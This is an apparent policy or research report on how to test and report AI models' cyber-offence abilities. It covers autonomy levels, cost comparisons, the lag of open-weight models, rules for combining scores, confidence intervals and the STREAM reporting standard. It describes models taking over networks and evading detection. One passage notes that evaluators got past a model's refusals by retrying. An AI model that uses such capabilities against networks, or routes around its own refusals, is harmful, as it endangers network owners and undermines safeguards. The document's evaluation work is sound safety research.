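Results on Zero Energy would make Meta's Cyber 1 seem more plausible, but they would not settle the question because the network's patches are old and the model starts inside it. Testing Cyber 1 would require an up-to-date network with multi-factor login, and the model would have to start outside it.

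### Comparing models through common tests

An outside body can avoid much of this interpretation by giving every developer's model the same tasks. For a fair comparison, it should also use the same scaffold, tools, token budget, number of attempts and treatment of refusals, and publish the results by autonomy level. Differences in scores then depend much more on the models, or how well each suits the scaffold, than on the testers' choices.

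In AISI's July 2026 comparison of open-weight and closed models, for example, every model had five attempts at each short task, within AISI's usual limit of 2.5 million tokens. AISI averaged most models' progress on "The Last Ones" over ten runs. To check whether the small token budget distorted the short-task results, AISI repeated the comparison on its full suite of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per task. The open models still matched the same closed ones.

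Models given the same token budget can cost very different amounts to run. At advertised prices, AISI puts a 100-million-token run at about $85 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could pay for 71 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run. If each DeepSeek run had an independent 1% chance of completing an attack, 71 runs would give a 51% chance of at least one success. Repeating the run wouldn't help if the model always failed at the same step. A report should give results at equal cost as well as at equal token budgets.

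The same scaffold may also suit some models better than others. AISI did no special tuning for the open models and thinks its results slightly understate what they can do. An attacker could also retrain an open model for cyber-offence. Safeguards made little difference in these tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

Common tests also leave out some of what the thresholds cover. AISI's runs were unassisted, so they don't measure how much a model helps a novice or an expert. A ranking of models also can't show whether any of them is dangerous enough to need new safeguards. The Forum recommends combining several kinds of evidence to decide that, but says it is still unclear which combination is enough.

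Developers could make their levels easier to compare by stating in advance which results on shared tests would count as crossing their thresholds. If one developer set its threshold at a 20% completion rate on a cyber range and another required 60% on the same range, readers could compare the two directly on that test. The main difficulty is that a fixed pass mark can quickly become obsolete. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports that the company's models' CTF scores rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI had retired the CTF suite it used to assess its High level because the scores were too high to be informative. A pass mark would therefore need a review date, or a harder test ready to replace the current one.

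Anthropic argues that nobody can yet specify in much detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and asks developers to make a reasoned case instead. A reasoned case can include evidence that a fixed test would miss. But Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different views of what makes a good case. If developers also ran common tests, their cases would share at least some evidence.

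### How far open-weight models trail

AISI reached its estimate of a 4-to-7-month lag by finding the closed model that performed about as well as each open one and comparing release dates:

lag = release date of the open model − release date of the matching closed model

The result depends on both the test and the open model.

| Open-weight model | Short tasks | "The Last Ones" |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Level with Claude Opus 4.6, 4 months older | As far as Claude Opus 4.5, nearly 7 months older |
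| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Behind Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

On the range, DeepSeek did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and, AISI notes, was not among the best models at cyber tasks even then. DeepSeek must therefore lag the leading closed models on this range by more than seven months. The 4-to-7-month estimate fits GLM-5.2 on both tests but DeepSeek only on short tasks.

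The choice of test also affects whether the gap appears to be closing. AISI's earlier internal tests, on open models released from January to September 2025, found a lag of 6 to 10 months. The lags of four and five months on short tasks are clearly smaller. The lags on cyber ranges, nearly seven months and more than seven, fall within or beyond the earlier estimate, so they are little evidence of a change. AISI gives the ranges less weight because it has fewer of them, but they more closely resemble the whole attacks that several thresholds describe.

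A lag of a given number of months represents a larger difference in ability when progress is faster. AISI estimates that time horizons double every 4.7 months. At that rate, a four-month lag corresponds to a 1.8-fold difference in time horizon, and a seven-month lag to a 2.8-fold difference.

The estimate also covers only levels of ability that open models have already reached. Neither of the two open models had matched Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, which both made large advances in April 2026. The lag at that level would be seven months if an open model first matched them in November 2026, or a year if that took until April 2027. AISI warns that its July result does not predict which will happen, and it planned to test another open model, Kimi K3, in the same way.

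The lag could also be smaller for skilled attackers who help the model, since most of GPT-5's lead over an open-weight model disappeared when experts took over in the professional-software tests.

For thresholds such as Amazon's, the lag also determines how long a closed model offers more help than public tools. A model that crosses such a threshold in January might provide no material uplift by August if a freely available model matches it by then. Attackers would be at least as capable as before, but a developer releasing a similar model in August could conclude that the release added little risk.

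## How to combine the results and lay out the report

A developer may test a model at several autonomy levels but makes one decision about whether to release it. Combining the results into one answer requires a rule, and every rule discards some information. The hypothetical profile below shows one model's successes in 20 attempts at each of three skills. In the supervised runs, a person only approves or blocks the model's actions.

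| Autonomy level | Getting into a network | Taking it over | Avoiding detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted | 19 (95%) | 18 (90%) | 12 (60%) |
| Supervised | 18 (90%) | 16 (80%) | 8 (40%) |
| Unassisted | 16 (80%) | 14 (70%) | 2 (10%) |

### Five rules and the decisions they suit

| Rule | Answer for this profile | Decision it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean, with equal weights | 68% | Whether a new version has improved overall on unchanged tests |
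| Best result at any level | 95%, for getting in with help | Whether any ability calls for safeguards or closer study |
| Weakest necessary skill | 10% unassisted, 60% assisted | Whether a complete attack on a monitored network is likely |
| Highest autonomy level at which the lower confidence limit passes 50% | Supervised, for taking over a network | How much human involvement an attacker still needs |
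| One ability score | 0.13 on an arbitrary scale, from the unassisted runs | How fast models are improving when they have taken different tests |

The weighted mean uses all 180 attempts, of which 123 succeeded. It would be the same if the successes were spread evenly over the nine cells, so it doesn't show the weakness in avoiding detection. The choice of weights can also decide which of two models scores higher. But if the tasks and weights stay fixed, the mean is an easy way to track one developer's progress.

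Taking the best result avoids overlooking one dangerous ability in a model that is poor at everything else. OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold works this way, since a model can reach it by meeting either of two conditions. This makes sense for safeguards, because attackers will use a model for whatever it does best.

Taking the highest of many noisy results tends to overstate the model's success rate. If the model's true success rate were 50% in all nine cells, each cell would have a 5.77% chance of showing 70% or more. The chance that at least one did so would be 1 − 0.9423⁹, or 41%. A tester should therefore repeat the best cell with fresh attempts before relying on its result.

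An attack that needs all three skills can't succeed more often than the model succeeds at its weakest one, so without help the attack succeeds at most 10% of the time. If success at each skill is independent of the others, the estimated success rate is about 6% (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.1). With help, the maximum rises to 60% and the estimate to 51%.

It can be hard to tell which skills are necessary. GPT-6 Astra averaged 52% on Irregular's evasion challenges, so a tester who treated evasion as necessary might have expected it to fail about half its runs on Zero Energy. It succeeded in every completed run, perhaps because nobody was monitoring that network.

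The confidence-limit rule gives the most independent level of working at which the lower confidence limit on a model's success rate meets a required rate. For taking over a network, the exact lower 95% limits are 68% for assisted runs, 56% for supervised and 46% for unassisted. With a required rate of 50%, the result is "supervised". If the tester had run 40 unassisted attempts and again seen 70% succeed, the lower limit would have been 53% and the result "unassisted".

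So a developer could make its model look less autonomous by running fewer tests. To prevent this, a tester who wants to rule out a danger should use the upper limit instead. In the invented profile, the upper limit for taking over a network without help is 88%, so the true rate could be above 50%. Of the nine results, only avoiding detection without help has an upper limit below 50% (32%).

Measure 4.1 of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls on companies that sign it to use "clear and measurable thresholds" and safety margins that account for uncertainty (as quoted by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI). Requiring the upper confidence limit to stay below the threshold is one way to build in such a margin.

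### When one ability score fails

A latent-ability model treats every test result as evidence about a single hidden quantity. The usual formula is logistic:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

Here θ is the model's ability, *d* is the difficulty of the test, and the slope *a* sets how sharply the success rate rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. A statistician estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores of many models on many tests. Adding the same number to every ability and difficulty leaves the predicted success rates unchanged, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

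For example, the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, puts general-purpose models on one scale using their scores on many benchmarks. The models don't all need to have been run on the same benchmarks, as long as the benchmarks are linked by models that were run on more than one. This is useful in cyber evaluation, where benchmarks soon become too easy.

The method works well when skills improve together, but it would fit the invented profile poorly. Suppose the three unassisted tests were equally hard for earlier models, so that *d* is 0 and *a* is 1 for each. The best-fitting ability is then 0.13, because it predicts the observed average of 53%. But it predicts 53% for every skill, while the actual results are 80%, 70% and 10%.

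Published results show the same problem. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, average success on CyScenarioBench rose from 27% to 59%. The odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) therefore rose 3.9-fold, from 0.37 to 1.44. If one ability determined the scores on both tests and their slopes were equal, the odds of success at evasion would also have risen 3.9-fold, taking the score from 51% to 80%, but the actual score was 52%.

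A statistician could improve the fit by giving the evasion test a slope near zero. But the index would then barely respond to evasion, so it still would not show that evasion had stopped improving.

A single ability score fails in a more basic way when the ranking of models changes with the level of autonomy. As long as the slopes are positive, the model with the higher ability has the higher predicted score on every test. A single score therefore can't fit results in which one model leads with human help and another leads when the models work alone. Separate scores for assisted and unassisted ability would fit these results, but reporting them amounts to publishing a capability profile.

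*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the US consultancy Booz Allen, already ranks models for cyber-offence on a single Cyber Weapon Index. It also argues that the unit of risk is increasingly the whole system, including the scaffold, tools and autonomy as well as the model. If that is right, each rank applies to a model in a particular configuration, which the ranking should state.

### What STREAM asks for

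A reader can apply a different rule only if the report contains the separate results and explains how the tester got them. Other fields have reporting standards, such as the CONSORT guidelines for clinical trials. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed one for AI evaluations after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The first version covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. The standard assesses how well a developer reports a test, not how good the test is, so a clear account of a poor test can score well.

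STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups. The last column below is a proposal for adapting each group to cyber tests at several autonomy levels.

| Group | Criteria | What the report should contain | What to add for cyber and autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat, the results that would rule the capability in or out, and an example task | The autonomy level at which the threat applies |
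| Construction and grading | 9 | The number and type of tasks, the scoring method and checks on the graders | Starting access, target defences and checks for cheating |
| Elicitation | 3 | The model version, active safeguards and methods used to get the best performance | Scaffold, budgets, opening instructions and a log of human interventions |
| Model performance | 3 | Typical or best scores, uncertainty, number of runs and results under other conditions | Separate results by autonomy level, steps reached, excluded runs and cost |
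| Baseline | 5 | Human performance, or another comparison and the reason for it | Success of people with ordinary tools, with and without the model |
| Interpretation | 5 | Conclusions, what would disprove them, forecasts, time for review and disagreements | The rule for combining results, chosen before testing |

McCaslin and colleagues expected that extending the standard to cybersecurity would be relatively straightforward. This is true of most of the standard, because model versions, numbers of runs and measures of uncertainty matter in any field.

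Six of the nine grading criteria concern human or AI graders. These criteria matter even when software can check for a flag, because a model can reach a flag by an unintended route. OpenAI found that the public grader for SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding flaws in browser engines, could not reliably identify the cause of a crash, so it added an AI agent to audit each solution. A report following STREAM would explain how that agent works and whether anyone compared its judgements with those of people or other graders.

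Autonomy needs its own criterion. STREAM comes closest to providing one when it asks for results under alternative conditions, but a developer could meet that request by testing two token budgets, without ever testing the model working with a person.

How refusals are counted can also affect the results of cyber evaluations, as it does in biological ones. In a biological test of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports a score of 63% if refusals count as failures and 90% if they count as successes. OpenAI uses the expert baseline of 80% as a warning mark, so whether the model exceeds it depends on how refusals are counted. A cyber report that gave only a solve rate could hide an equally large effect.

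### What three model reports left out

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) assessed the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against the STREAM criteria. For most tests, two analysts judged each criterion independently, and then all three authors settled any disagreements. They sent the results to the companies for comment.

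Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, and eight of those were fully met. No report met the other seven. The total is probably 23 instead of 28 because some criteria are alternatives. For example, a test graded by an AI model can skip the three criteria on human graders, and a test with a human baseline can skip the two for tests without one.

Individual tests were reported less thoroughly than these combined figures suggest. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test but only 8 of 22 for another. The best-reported test reached 11 of 23 for Claude Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Reed and colleagues think developers could improve their reporting a lot by copying each other's best practice.

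The seven criteria that no report met include example questions, full details of elicitation, and concrete conditions that would disprove the conclusions. The missing elicitation details would matter even more in a cyber report, because the scaffold and a person's hints can decide the result.

The choice of test format can hide differences between models. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. When the test's makers later used a harder format that requires every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reporting results at only one autonomy level could hide differences in the same way.

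The study is a starting point and does not measure current practice. The three reports appeared before STREAM, and Reed and colleagues chose them partly because they were unusually detailed. The study also excluded human uplift trials and red-teaming, the tests in which people are most involved.

Pass marks remain a weak point in cyber reporting. The Future of Life Institute found no clear link between OpenAI's or Anthropic's 2025 thresholds and particular tests. xAI set numerical limits, such as answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions, but did not tie them to any threat scenario.

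OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra uses both approaches. It gives an indicative threshold for each biological test, often based on the scores of named groups of experts. Its written account of the cyber tests gives no comparable thresholds, so readers can see that OpenAI judged that the model met the Critical threshold, but not which scores would have changed that judgement.

### GPT-6 Astra in one table

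A model report could put its main results in a table with at least one row per autonomy level. If the tests at one level differ, each test needs its own row.

The example uses OpenAI's system card, Irregular's assessment, and accounts of the Zero Energy test by Help Net Security and Mathur. "Not tested" means the tester did not run that condition. "Not disclosed" means these accounts give no figure. A zero belongs only where a tester ran attempts and all of them failed, as GPT-6 Astra's did on Irregular's seven Elite challenges.

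| Autonomy level | Human involvement | Task set | Starting access | Defenders | Budget | Attempts | Solve rate (95% interval) | Steps reached | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted | Advice or shared work | Zero Energy | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Supervised | Approving or blocking actions | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
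| Unassisted | None | Zero Energy | Inside the network, no account | Automated protection, no people | Limit not disclosed | 12, one cut short | 11 of 11, 100% (72% to 100%) | Final goal in all 11; not disclosed for the interrupted run | Median $429 per success |
| Unassisted | None reported | CyScenarioBench, 10 scenarios | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 59% on average (interval needs the number of attempts) | Not disclosed | About a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's per success |
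| Unassisted | None reported | FrontierCyber, 226 challenges | Varies by challenge | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 86 challenges solved, 38% (32% to 45%) | Not disclosed | About a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's per success |
| Unassisted | Safety supervision and one follow-up task | One hardened browser | Source code, builds, research tools and web access | Not disclosed | Up to 64 subagents, other limits not disclosed | Not disclosed | One success reported, rate not disclosed | Working attack on the official release | Not disclosed; 41 hours in total |

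The table shows that almost all the published evidence is at one autonomy level. A single score for GPT-6 Astra would suggest that testers had covered the other levels too.

The two intervals measure different kinds of uncertainty. The Zero Energy interval covers chance variation between runs on one network. The FrontierCyber interval treats the challenges as a random sample of similar ones and shows how much the total could depend on which ones Irregular included. A report should state what it is counting, such as runs or challenges. The relative costs are Irregular's estimate across all its suites and assume the same price per token for both models.

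The browser row is the hardest to place because OpenAI doesn't report whether the supervising experts ever blocked an action. If they regularly blocked actions, the run belongs at the supervised level.

Some of the missing information would be easy to supply. AISI's chart captions, for example, give the number of runs and the token limit for each group of models. The "steps reached" column is harder to fill for a network without a planned route. The seven broad stages in Booz Allen's description of an attack, from reconnaissance to control of the network, could serve as a rough common scale, which would show whether GPT-5.6 Sol's failed runs on Zero Energy stopped near the start or near the end.

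Reports should also print their scores as text. OpenAI's system card shows several cyber results only in charts, so some readers will rely on second-hand tables such as the one in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. According to noze, GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% on OpenAI's set of 20 recent browser-engine flaws and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.5%. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the older public set.

Readers who don't know the number of attempts could easily misread that drop as proof that the model had memorised the older flaws. ExploitBench counts the best of five attempts at each flaw, while OpenAI describes the newer results as success rates. A model with an independent 39% chance of success on each attempt would succeed at least once in five attempts on 92% of flaws (1 − 0.61⁵). This difference in counting could explain most of the drop, though OpenAI also found direct evidence that the model had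 recalled an old flaw. The two percentages would fit ten attempts at each of the 20 flaws, with 78 and 23 successes, but readers should not have to infer the number of attempts.

### Objections to separate reporting

Decision-makers need one answer, which a report can give without averaging the results. It can open with the decision, state the rule behind it, and then give the separate results. For the invented model, the report might begin: "We will add safeguards, because the model took over a network under supervision in 16 of 20 attempts, and we had decided in advance to act if the lower confidence limit passed 50%." An official who cares more about unattended attacks can look at the unassisted row.

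Reporting results separately makes disagreement about which risks matter most visible, though it won't resolve it. A weighted score hides that disagreement because it reflects only the priorities of whoever chose the weights. Journalists may still pick the most dramatic number, as several did with the fastest time on Zero Energy, so testers would do well to choose the headline figure themselves.

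Human help is expensive, but a tester can reduce the cost by repeating only a random sample of the tasks the model failed alone. Suppose a model solves 25 of 40 tasks alone, and help takes two hours per task at $150 an hour. Repeating all 40 tasks with help would cost $12,000, while repeating eight of the 15 failed tasks would cost $2,400.

If the helper gets the model through six of those eight, the best estimate is that help would recover 75% of all the failures, with an interval from 35% to 97%. The assisted solve rate on the 40 tasks would then be about 91%, and plausibly between 76% and 99%. This estimate is imprecise, but it is enough to show that the unassisted rate of 62.5% understates what the model can do with help. The tester would also need unaided retries as a control, which take only computing time.

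When a model succeeds alone in every run, as GPT-6 Astra did on Zero Energy, help can't raise the solve rate. The money for testing it with help is better spent on a harder network or on trials with novices, which have no cheap substitute, to find out whether they can start such runs.

**Published detail may help attackers.** Product names and working methods can reveal how to break into a system, which is why OpenAI withholds them. Most of the table carries little risk because it gives only counts, intervals, budgets and autonomy levels.

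McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers give sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print a statement from that body in the report. Reed and colleagues counted a criterion as met when a developer explained an omission and supplied such a statement. Developers can also redact an example task instead of omitting it.

The objection applies more strongly to a detailed log of human help. If a report identifies the exact step where a model stalls and the hint that lets it continue, attackers can also learn from it how to use the model. The public version could give the number and broad kind of interventions, such as "two suggestions about what to try next", and only the independent body would see the exact wording. Even then, attackers could see from the table which models are most useful to them. Publishing any cyber score carries that risk, including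 a combined one.

**Small groups give noisy figures.** Splitting results into groups widens the confidence intervals. If 30 of 60 attempts succeed, the 95% interval runs from 37% to 63%. If those attempts are split into three groups of 20 with ten successes each, each group's interval runs from 27% to 73%. But the narrower interval describes the average over the three groups, so it is little use to a reader who needs the success rate for one of them.

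A pooled score from many tasks can look more precise than it is. SRE-Bench has 262 programs for the model to analyse, but they are versions of only 19 originals. Treating the 262 as independent gives GPT-6 Astra's first-attempt score of 88% an interval of roughly 84% to 92%. If all the versions of an original succeeded or failed together, the effective sample size would be 19, and 17 successes out of 19 gives an interval of 67% to 99%.

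Statisticians can reduce the noise by pulling each group's result part of the way towards the overall average:

adjusted rate = w × group rate + (1 − w) × overall rate

The weight *w* is larger when the group has more attempts or when groups truly differ. With *w* at 0.8, the invented model's unassisted score for avoiding detection would move from 10% to about 19%, toward its 53% average over unassisted runs. This adjustment reduces error on average across many groups, but it can overstate a skill that truly lags behind the rest. A report that uses adjusted rates should print the raw counts beside them.

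Running more attempts is the better remedy, and a tester can run them on the tasks where they could change the decision. If the threshold is 50%, the invented model's score for avoiding detection unassisted is already clearly below it. The model took over a network unassisted in 14 of 20 attempts, but its true success rate could still be above or below 50%, so the next 20 attempts should go to that task.
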